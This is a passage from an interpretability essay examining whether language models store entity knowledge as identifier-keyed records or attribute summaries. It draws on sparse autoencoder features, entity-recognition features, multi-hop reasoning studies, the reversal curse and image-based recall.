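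The penalty also means that finding a feature for a single entity doesn't show that the model uses an identifier for it. Suppose the vector at "Paris" is the sum of three attributes, "French", "capital" and "large city", which are perpendicular directions of length 1. The autoencoder can rebuild the vector with three features that each have an activation of 1, for a total of 3. It can also use a single "Paris" feature that points along the sum and has an activation of √3, or about 1.73. Both versions are exact, but the single feature has the smaller penalty. If Paris appears often enough in the training data to be worth including in the dictionary, training will favour a "Paris" feature, even though the model in this example represents Paris only by its attributes.

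### What a feature reads and writes

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of directions, though researchers often equate it with its decoder direction. The encoder direction determines which vectors activate the feature, and the decoder direction is what the feature contributes to the vector when it is active.

This resembles a neuron's key and value, except that the autoencoder is a separate network that researchers attach to the model, so the model itself never calculates fᵢ. If an encoder direction responds to "Golden Gate Bridge", the vectors it responds to have something in common, but this doesn't show whether the model produced that common part by looking up a name or by matching attributes.

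We can learn more about the model from the decoder direction, because later layers process whatever lies along it. It may raise the scores of particular words. It may also change which positions the attention heads attend to from the token where the feature is active, or how strongly later positions attend to that token. A feature can therefore affect recall without raising the score of any recognisable word.

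To find out what a feature does in a given text, researchers subtract fᵢdᵢ from the residual stream and run the remaining layers. Liu and Deng did this in Gemma 2 9B (one of Google's open models) and Llama 3.1 8B for features whose decoder directions favour a coherent group of words. They compared each one with a feature of similar strength that was active at the same position but favoured no such group. Removing the coherent feature had the larger effect on the score of its top word in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. However, only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models counted as coherent at their chosen cut-offs, so a word list will often reveal little about what a feature does.

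In Llama, features tied to particular input words were common in the early layers and nearly absent after the first third of the model. Features that favour particular output words became more common with depth. A label for a name may therefore be easier to find in early layers than in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where the model has probably added many attributes to the vector at the name.

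### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The 2026 edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature in the largest dictionary that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Essentially all the texts that activate it most strongly refer to the bridge. It also activates more weakly on texts about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well about 1,000 of the activating texts fit the interpretation that the feature represents the bridge, and it rated the strong activations as fitting very well.

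*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature's name is misleading, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues point out that the strongest activations influence the model most, which is a reasonable defence of the name. But the weak activations matter here because a summary of attributes would partly match another bridge, whereas a patient number doesn't partly match a patient with similar injuries. The weak activations might also come from an imperfect dictionary, or from features that interfere with each other because they are not quite perpendicular.

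The decoder directions give clearer evidence of attributes. The directions closest to the bridge's include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. The directions for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park are further from it, and those for tourist attractions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. Arbitrary identifiers would not be arranged like this, so the bridge's direction probably includes some of its attributes, although it could also include an identifier.

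Templeton and colleagues also set the feature to ten times its maximum activation while the model was answering questions, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the direction affects the model's output in a way that fits the interpretation. But as with the Obama neuron, the direction could be either a label that later layers use to look up facts or a summary of the bridge's attributes.

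### Which entities get a feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested which things have their own features by giving the model short prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five most active features at the last token. A Claude model wrote an explanation of each feature, and a human rater decided whether any explanation specifically indicated Feynman. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman did not count, but one for mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, barely qualified. Distinguishing a feature for a person from one for a description of him was therefore partly a matter of judgement.

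Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. Larger dictionaries included rarer things. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a feature became more likely than not at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of live features)

A live feature was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, and something mentioned once in 12 million tokens had a little better than an even chance of having a feature. For a similar chance, something mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features.

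The number of entity features is a poor estimate of the number of files, because a larger dictionary finds more entities in the same model. The frequencies also don't show how training affects the model, because the autoencoders and the model learned from similar texts, so a rare borough would be rare for both.

A model can also have information about a borough that has no feature of its own. It may describe the borough through attributes shared with other places. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example that two general features, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", would be enough to specify New York City. Alternatively, the model may have an identifier for the borough in the part of the vector that the dictionary fails to rebuild.

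### Ways in which a feature can persist

An identifier for an entity's file should reappear whenever the entity does. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activates for the bridge in many kinds of text, including travel advice and film dialogue, but other kinds of persistence need separate evidence.

One question is whether the same entity feature is active whichever relation the prompt asks about. In "The Golden Gate Bridge was designed by", it must be, because the vector at the name can't depend on the words after it. Researchers learn more from prompts that put the relation first, such as "The designer of the Golden Gate Bridge was". Wang and Xu found that whole subject vectors worked almost as well in other questions with this word order, but they didn't test separate features. To show that one feature serves several relations, researchers would need to remove it and check whether all the answers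 get worse.

An entity's feature could also be active at later tokens. In "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, and it is painted", the bridge's feature might be active again at "it", or attention heads might retrieve information about the bridge from the tokens of its name. Activity at "it" would suggest that the model keeps track of the entity through the sentence. However, a feature for San Francisco as a topic could also stay active, so researchers would need a sentence that names two bridges and then uses a pronoun for only one of them.

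The Golden Gate Bridge feature also seems to persist across languages. The researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses, and this feature had the highest average activation in all six. But these sentences describe the bridge as well as name it. The Chinese one, for example, says that it is a suspension bridge in San Francisco, California, that crosses the strait between the bay and the Pacific. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the activation came from the name.

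The feature also responds to images of the bridge, although the autoencoder learned only from text. According to Anthropic, features for entities generally respond to images and to names or descriptions in many languages.

Not every feature works across languages. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing scores 0.5. On French translations of the sentences, the score fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A living room isn't a named entity, but the example shows that a feature that seems to represent a thing may instead represent an expression in one language.

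Features can also survive further training. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in the base version of Gemma 2 that also affected the chat-trained version's answers. These features mark whether the model knows an entity, and many entities share them, so the result doesn't show that features for single entities also survive.

Persistence is hardest to establish across separately trained autoencoders. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that identically trained autoencoders learn different features. The model is the same, so what it has stored about the Golden Gate Bridge can't depend on which autoencoder researchers train. A feature that appears in only one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence of how the model divides up its information.

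### Features that split and merge

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers match features. They can compare the features' decoder directions or check whether the features are active on the same texts, and these methods can give opposite results. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can point in the same direction and never be active together, or point in perpendicular directions and always be active together, even when both dictionaries rebuild the vectors exactly.

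They measure the similarity of two features' activations, h and k, as

ρ = E[hk] / √(E[h²] × E[k²])

where E means the average over the texts. Suppose one dictionary has a single San Francisco feature, and another divides exactly the same activations between a feature for tourism in San Francisco, with 80 per cent of the squared activation, and one for its politics, with 20 per cent. The single feature has a similarity of √0.8, or about 0.89, to the tourism feature and √0.2, or about 0.45, to the politics feature. The politics feature looks like a poor match, although the two together reproduce the original perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore let each feature's activity be spread over several counterparts, which recovers the shares of 80 and 20 per cent in this simplified case.

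When one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several in a larger one, researchers call it feature splitting. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that a San Francisco feature in its smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Better matching of features across dictionaries could show that they agree more than they seem to, but it wouldn't show whether the model itself has one record for San Francisco, eleven, or none.

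In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs where both apply. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for bridges and another for the Golden Gate Bridge. To reduce the penalty, the autoencoder can leave the general feature off whenever the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and include "bridge" in the specific feature's direction. The specific feature will then look like a summary of attributes, even if the model has a separate identifier. In the Paris example, the penalty had the opposite effect and produced an apparent identifier from attributes alone. Inspecting a dictionary therefore can't establish whether a model uses an identifier or a summary of attributes.

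### Testing for a label or a summary

Researchers could test the Golden Gate Bridge feature by separating its known attributes from the rest of its direction. They would first find directions for attributes such as being a bridge, being in San Francisco and attracting tourists. If these directions, u₁, u₂ and so on, are perpendicular and have length 1, the part of the decoder direction d that contains none of them is

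d′ = d − (d·u₁)u₁ − (d·u₂)u₂ − …

Researchers would then ask the model "In which year did X open?" and add d′ to the vector at X. If adding d′ made the model answer 1937, and adding similar leftovers from other bridges did not, d′ would be working like a label. If d′ had no effect but the removed attributes did, the model would be using a description.

The leftover direction might still contain attributes the researchers missed, including the year itself. To check, they could fix the outputs of the later MLP layers at X to their values without d′, as in the test proposed for the Obama neuron. Even if the model still gave the answer, the year might not be in d′, because attention heads could supply it, as some heads in GPT-2 seem to do for other facts.

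A complementary test would give the model the bridge's real name. Researchers would remove the features for the bridge's attributes and keep d′, then do the reverse. If only removing d′ stops the model from recalling the opening year, the model probably uses the name to look up the year through an identifier. If the model still answers correctly from the attributes alone, it can also find the bridge by description. Removing many features at once could disrupt the model, so a fair comparison would also remove equally strong features unrelated to the bridge.

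### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues studied features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about an entity, but not which entity it is. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, about 7,500 to 10,900 of each, and asked Gemma 2 about their attributes. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

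They then looked at existing sparse autoencoders for every layer and calculated a separation score for each feature:

s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

A feature that was active for 90 per cent of known players and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85 for players. For unknown-entity features, the subtraction is reversed. To find features that work for every entity type, Ferrando and colleagues judged each feature by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and left out features that were often active on random text. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

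The known-entity feature activates on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan". They also distinguish the film *12 Angry Men* from an invented "20 Angry Men", and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine". A rough resemblance to a famous name therefore seems insufficient to activate the known-entity feature. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often, as expected.

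These features signal that the model recognizes an entity, but the signal is the same for every recognized entity, so it can't identify which one. This fits looking up an entity, but a model that matches descriptions could produce a similar signal whenever something it has stored fits well enough. The features might also register only that the fragments of a name often appear together. To tell familiarity from knowledge, researchers would need names that the model has seen many times but can say nothing about, and these are hard to find.

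Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on Gemma's chat version, which has learned to decline some questions it can't answer. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities while adding a feature's direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question. With the unknown-entity feature added, Gemma 2 2B refused almost every time for all four entity types. With the known-entity feature added, it refused slightly less often than usual. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

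The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so adding them was a drastic intervention. In a gentler test, Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction by changing the weights so that no component could write along it. The model then refused much less often, which suggests that it uses this direction in ordinary runs.

The features also affect recall, which comes before any refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, heads that fetch attributes attend more to the names of known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature at a well-known name reduced this attention, while adding the known-entity feature increased it. The features thus help control whether later layers use the subject representation.

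A model can therefore recognise a name without knowing any facts about it. Without any intervention, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. When Ferrando and colleagues added the known-entity feature, it made up an answer. This artificially creates a situation that file retrieval predicts could occur, in which a model recognises a name but finds an empty file. The result supports file retrieval only modestly, because the researchers imposed the recognition signal from outside, and a false signal of a good match to a description could have the same effect.

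### Refusal as the default

In Gemma, the unknown-entity feature promotes refusals. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a different arrangement in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the model refuses by default and recognising a name suppresses the refusal. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) list a feature from that study that stands for "Can't answer".

The two arrangements would look much the same in ordinary use, because both lead to answers about familiar names and refusals about unfamiliar ones, but interventions can distinguish them. If refusal is the default, strengthening the signal for known names should prevent many refusals. In Gemma 2 2B, this prevented only a few, while removing the unknown-entity direction prevented many more. Gemma therefore seems to rely more on a signal that a name is unfamiliar.

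A default refusal would also make mistakes likely when a name is familiar but the model has stored little about the entity, because recognising the name could suppress the refusal and leave the model to guess. This is easiest to understand if recognising a name and retrieving facts about the entity are separate steps. Such a mistake doesn't show whether retrieval, when there are facts to retrieve, uses an identifier or attributes.

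### Guessing from the form of a name

Ferrando and colleagues also ran Gemma on sentences about invented things, such as the "Myroskian Sea" and "Quixium alloy". The model can't have learned any facts about them, but the words "Sea" and "alloy" indicate what kind of thing each one is. A model could therefore mention ships or melting points without recognising either name.

The same may happen with people. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born, it answered "Berlin, Germany". They don't explain this answer, but the model may have guessed from the surname, which looks German. As they added more of the unknown-entity feature, the answer shortened to "Germany" and then became a refusal. With still more, the model began to describe a professional soccer player and changed the surname to "Barnhart".

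If the model did guess, its process was closer to matching a description than to looking up an entity. The form of the name would suggest the attribute "German", which would suggest a likely birthplace, as it would for anyone with a German-looking name. Researchers could test this with invented players whose names look Italian, Japanese or Norwegian. If the birthplaces followed the form of the names, the model would be using shared attributes. Researchers could then check whether the unknown-entity feature stops these guesses without changing the model's recall of facts about well-known players.

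Guesses of this kind can also affect the labels in the original experiment. An entity counted as known if the model gave two right answers about it, and a model might guess a city's country from its name and its rough population from what is typical. Ferrando and colleagues accept that some entities may be mislabeled. The sharp difference between "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Joordan" suggests that guessing doesn't explain the main result, since both names offer nearly the same clues.

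### Comparisons with simpler methods

If sparse autoencoders find the units that a model uses, their features should help researchers read information out of it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a place is in Manhattan. They compared probes (simple classifiers) trained on the features with probes trained directly on the vectors of Gemma 2 9B.

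For each task, they chose the best method on one set of examples and measured its accuracy on another, with and without feature-based probes among the options. Feature-based probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average performance. The features also didn't help consistently when there were few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples.

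Automatic descriptions of features can also be wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989, but a language model described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the feature descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

Peng and colleagues reply that these tasks all start from a concept researchers already have in mind. A rebuilt vector contains no more information than the original, so a probe trained on features has no obvious advantage over one trained on the original vector. They think sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand, and cite successes in suggesting hypotheses and in tracing what a model represents while it works on a task.

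I think this reply is right about the Golden Gate Bridge feature, since nobody had to label texts about the bridge before training the autoencoder. It is weaker for the known-entity features, because Ferrando and colleagues sorted the entities into known and unknown before they searched for features. A simple probe trained on the same labels might have found a similar direction.

A result that Kantamneni and colleagues mention only briefly counts more strongly against treating features as entries in an entity's file. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small on the *RAVEL* task of changing one fact about a city while preserving the others. The features separated geographical facts less well than the model's own neurons did. This test doesn't depend on whether researchers knew the concept beforehand, because it measures whether the dictionary separates attributes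 in the same way the model does. GPT-2 small is old and small, and other dictionaries may do better, but features evidently don't provide clean file entries automatically.

### What features add to neurons and patching

Entity features can reveal patterns that no single neuron contains. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the features, even the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. So an entity without an entity cell could still have a recognisable direction spread over many neurons. This matters most for models such as Llama and Mistral, where few convincing entity cells have been found.

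Features also allow smaller interventions than patching a whole vector. Researchers can subtract the Golden Gate Bridge feature, leave the rest of the vector in place, and test whether the model's recall of a fact about the bridge depends on that feature. But if the feature has absorbed an attribute such as "bridge", subtracting it removes that attribute too, and a wrong answer could come from losing either the entity or the attribute. Repeating the subtraction with several separately trained dictionaries would help, since they are unlikely to combine the same attributes in the same way.

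## Reaching an entity through a description or a picture

Most of the experiments so far gave the model the subject's name. A query such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" instead describes the subject, Texas, which researchers call the bridge entity. If the model stores a record for each entity, the description should first lead to Texas, and the capital should then come from the same record that the name "Texas" retrieves. If the model matches descriptions, it can go straight to whatever best fits "capital" and "connected with Dallas" without identifying Texas first. Such queries therefore directly test which method the model uses.

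Searching for the bridge entity inside the model doesn't settle whether the model looks up an entity or matches a description. A representation that looks like Texas could be a set of Texan attributes, and a model that does store facts by entity might show no bridge entity because it has also memorised the whole sentence. We also need to know whether the description gives access to the same information as the name.

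### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas query with "Austin". They built a stand-in for the model in which 30 million features replace the MLP neurons, worked out which features activate which others, and grouped related features by hand. In the stand-in, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and the features for "capital" then promote "Austin". A shortcut that bypasses Texas operates alongside these two steps.

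The stand-in only approximates the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the steps in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to output other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features barely changed the Texas features, but the model no longer output a capital.

They also ran the query with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they ran the Dallas query again with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated, the model answered "Sacramento". The step that finds the capital therefore depends on the state, no matter which city led to that state.

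Both queries ask for a capital, though, and neither names the state. To show that the description leads to the same stored information as the name, researchers would have to take the California features from a text that names California and use them to answer a different question, such as who governs the state. The features could also be a summary of California's attributes. Some replacements that weren't American states needed stronger activation to change the answer, which suggests that the features represent the kind of place as well as the specific place.

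Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present only the successes. The Dallas example shows that a large model can take the intermediate step, but not how often models do.

### When the first step finishes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for bridge entities in six Llama and Pythia models. In one of their queries, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They left out queries that the model still answered correctly when part of the query was removed, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", because the model could have reached the answer without the bridge entity.

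This filter removed 10 to 14 per cent of the queries, depending on the model. It could remove a query only if the model produced the right answer, so shortcuts may account for a much larger share of the models' correct answers.

Biran and colleagues then used the *Patchscopes* method to make the model describe the vector at the end of "Imagine". The bridge entity appeared in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, mostly from early layers. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average when the model answered correctly. At the last token, the final answer first appeared at layer 16.9.

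Finding Lennon in the vector at "Imagine" is ambiguous evidence, because he is one of the song's attributes and subject enrichment might add him there even if the question were about the song's release year. The last token is more informative. Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity there in 34 to 75 per cent of correctly answered cases, so the model often carries information about Lennon to the position where it has to find his wife.

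The models also failed on many queries whose two halves they could answer separately. Biran and colleagues suspected that the models identify Lennon too late in these cases, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about his wife. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on average in the failed cases than in the successful ones. The difference was largest in Llama 3 8B, where it appeared at layer 11.9 in the failed cases and 8.9 in the successful ones.

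To test this explanation, they took a vector from a later layer, put it back at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. This runs the vector through the earlier layers a second time. For 32 to 66 per cent of the failed queries, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

In those figures, a query counts as rescued if any pair of layers works, and a 40-layer model has about 780 pairs. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would do so for about 54 per cent of queries. Pairs are far from independent, and the successes clustered in particular regions, such as early layers on the receiving end, which luck would not explain. The result therefore supports the explanation, but the percentages are an upper limit on what a fixed choice of layers could achieve.

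If the explanation is right, how easily a model can recall facts about an entity depends on how the prompt identifies it. When the prompt names John Lennon, the early layers can add facts about him. If the prompt only describes him, the model may not identify him until after those layers, and it would then need another copy of the facts in later layers. A hospital needs only one set of records, because a receptionist can open the same file whether she identifies a patient by number or by injuries.

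### How often models skip the bridge

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measures how often models fail on a two-step question when they can answer each step separately. Across four tasks, including naming the capital of the country where a park is located and giving the birth year of a book's author, the failure rate fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 per cent in the largest. Models that write out their reasoning did better. OpenAI's o4-mini failed on 18 per cent of these questions, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that answers directly.

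They then examined how Llama 3 3B reaches its correct answers. At each layer, they converted the vector into words and noted the rank of the intermediate answer. They scored each example as 1 divided by the best rank the intermediate answer reached in any layer. For 82 per cent of the examples, the score was either at least 0.5 (the intermediate answer ranked first or second in some layer) or below 0.1 (it never ranked in the top ten).

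In most tasks, the intermediate answer appeared either very often or very rarely. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite almost always appeared first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. For example, the model could answer 1942 for *Cape Fear* without any visible trace of Martin Scorsese. The conversion into words might miss a director that the model represents in another form, but the *Patchscopes* method and interventions on the vectors gave similar results.

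The presence of the intermediate answer correlated only weakly with accuracy (r² = 0.22). It correlated much more strongly with whether a simple mapping could turn the input vector for the question's subject into the output vector for the answer (r² = 0.65). Where such a mapping worked well, the model tended to skip the intermediate step. A model might have learned to associate a film directly with a year, or might estimate the year from the film's age, in either case without using stored information about the director.

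Other work also finds that models sometimes identify the intermediate entity and sometimes skip it. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), Gemma 2 27B continues lists of pairs such as "Sydney, Canberra" and "Lausanne, Bern", and a small set of attention heads identifies the country, which never appears in the list. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes neurons that link the first and last entities directly, so that the model never represents the one in between.

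Experiments with artificial facts let researchers control what a model learns. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traced a trained model in which the bridge entity was strongly present by layer 5, before the second step began. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, after which a model could combine facts in ways it had never seen. However, the solution the paper found in a one-layer model was a shortcut, so a correct answer to a new combination doesn't prove that the model went through the bridge entity.

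### The reversal curse

A model may fail to get from a description to an entity even when it has learned that very description. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this by further training GPT-3 on facts about invented people. For one group of people, the name came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for a separate group, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". Each group had 30 facts, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The table gives the percentage of questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly.

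| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The figure of 50.0 is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, given "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the model assigned the name Daphne Barrington no higher probability than a random name from the training set. A larger dataset did not help, and neither did adding other people whose facts appeared in both orders. Yet a model can reverse a statement that is in its prompt, where its attention heads have access to both halves.

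Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real facts. It could name a parent for 79 per cent of the celebrities they asked about, giving 1,573 parent-child pairs. It could name the child when given the parent for only 33 per cent of those pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

This is less direct evidence than the experiment with invented people, because Berglund and colleagues didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training texts. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

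### Why reversal fails and what helps

GPT-3 learns to predict what comes next, so a sentence that starts with "Daphne Barrington" and then mentions her film trains it to recall the film from her name, but not her name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in a text. GLM scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored 0.

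The models could instead fail to understand inverse relations, for example that if Mary is Tom's mother, then Tom is Mary's son. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) distinguished between these two explanations in controlled experiments and concluded that word order is the cause. When the training data included both orders, the models did almost equally well in both directions.

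Several remedies therefore change the data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping the words of a name in their normal order. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a billion-parameter model's success rate from nearly zero to 50 per cent without giving it the reversed facts.

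A model that can recall a fact in both directions may still not store it as a single record. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models trained to fill in masked words, which can learn to reverse facts. They found little evidence that one representation serves both directions. The distances between the models' vectors, and the results of simple classifiers trained on those vectors, were more consistent with two separate entries for each fact.

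Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer an explanation that bears on files. They first gave each invented entity its own vector instead of a name made of tokens. They trained the model on many facts in both directions and tested whether it could reverse others that it had been trained on in only one. It ranked the right answer near the top, with an average score between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first. When Wang and Sun replaced the vectors with two-token names, ordinary transformers scored 0.

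A transformer can thus learn reversal if an entity has the same label as subject and as answer, as it would with a file number. With ordinary names, the model builds a vector for the entity in the lower layers when it reads the name, but has to produce a different vector in the upper layers when the entity is the answer. Wang and Sun suggest that the model fails to connect the two. If they are right, the information a model has about Mary Lee Pfeiffer when it reads about her is partly separate from the information it has when it has to name her.

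They also blame interference between names during training. Let a and b be the vectors that the last early MLP layer produces for two people, and let α and β be the activations of its neurons for their names. If one training step should push a in the direction p and b in the direction q, the change to a is actually

η|α|²p + η(α·β)q

where η is the size of the step. If α and β both have length 1 and an overlap of 0.5, half of the change meant for b also affects a. ROME's edits can spill over in the same way.

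Wang and Sun tested this with a modified model that predicts an entity's internal vector instead of its name. It learned reversal to a considerable extent, but did worse as more entities shared a first or last name. In deeper versions, success could fall to almost zero when 20 entities shared each first or last name. A special memory layer that keeps overlapping names apart reduced the damage. Confusion between overlapping names is what we would expect if the model looks up entities by name. However, the invented entities had randomly assigned partners and no other attributes, so the experiment could not test whether the model also confuses people with similar descriptions.

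### Reverse questions in recent models

Recent models have much less trouble with facts from ordinary text. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for what came later in the original text, and a reverse question asks for what came first. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The direct question would be "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and the reverse question would be "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"

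They considered only facts that a model could reproduce when given the original passage up to the missing words. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of the direct questions and 74 per cent of the reverse questions. All but one of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

These figures don't show that newer models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order. Wikipedia facts often appear elsewhere, so the training data may well include both orders. A model could also get around the problem by reasoning. For instance, it could think of bands from Manchester and check where each one first played.

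When the questions were multiple-choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions but can't always recall it. That doesn't follow, because the options in a reverse question include "Oasis", and a model that can only get from Oasis to the Boardwalk could find the answer by checking each option in that direction.

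### Whether names are the keys

The reversal curse is difficult to explain if models recall facts by matching descriptions. After training on Daphne Barrington, the model can output the title of the film she directed, but prompting it with the film doesn't make her name any more likely. If it found people by comparing a description with what it had stored about them, the film should be enough to retrieve her name. In a memory whose keys are identical to its values, any part of the content can retrieve the rest, while a memory with separate keys and values works in only one direction, as GPT-3 did.

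Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence that models often look up facts by name. They trained six small chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented people and added four-option multiple-choice questions. For facts learned with the name first, the models chose the right answer 65 to 78 per cent of the time, whether the question gave the name or the description. A model can answer either kind of question by recalling the description that goes with each name it is given.

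When Lin and colleagues asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began it with a name. Starting with a name hurt the models on facts they had learned with the description first. They produced the right name with scores of 85 to 94 per cent when given only the description, but did little better than guessing when choosing among four names. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed it and chose him.

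But the same facts are also the best evidence against a store keyed only by names. Those scores of 85 to 94 per cent show that a description works well as a key if it came first in training. The model then recalls almost nothing when given the name "Uriah Hawthorne", although a file under that name should contain the one thing it has learned about him. Models may prefer to start with names because ordinary texts tend to introduce people that way, rather than because of how they store facts.

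A simpler reading of both results is that the expression that comes first becomes the key and what follows becomes the value. This is compatible with files when the fact is about two people. In Goodman's example of Holloway and Bach, a model trained on one sentence would put the belief in the file of the man mentioned first. The reading is harder to reconcile with files when the fact is about one person, because Hawthorne's name and his description should lead to the same file. The curse is therefore stronger evidence that keys are separate from contents than that each key stands for an entity.

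A defender of files could reply that the experiments add a few sentences about unfamiliar people to a model that has finished most of its training. Someone who appears in thousands of texts is described in many ways, with the name before or after the description, so a model has far more opportunity to connect the two. The Dallas example fits this reply because texts often describe Texas without naming it. But frequent exposure could also create many separate links that happen to agree, like the two entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found.

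### Recognising a picture too late

A photograph can identify an entity without a name or a verbal description. Vision-language models usually have a separate network that turns an image into vectors, and an adapter that passes them to a language model. If the language model stores its facts about the Perito Moreno Glacier as a single entry, a photograph of the glacier should retrieve that entry just as the name does.

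*Too Late to Recall* compared 14 such models with the text-only models they were built on or, if there was no separate text model, with their own answers to text prompts. Each model first identified the entity in the picture, and only correctly identified pictures counted. The model then answered a factual question about the entity, such as which country it is in. In 11 of the 14 cases, accuracy was lower with the picture than with the name. The table gives some of the results in per cent. The last column shows results when the model reasoned in writing before answering.

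| Model | Name in text | Picture | Picture, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 48 |
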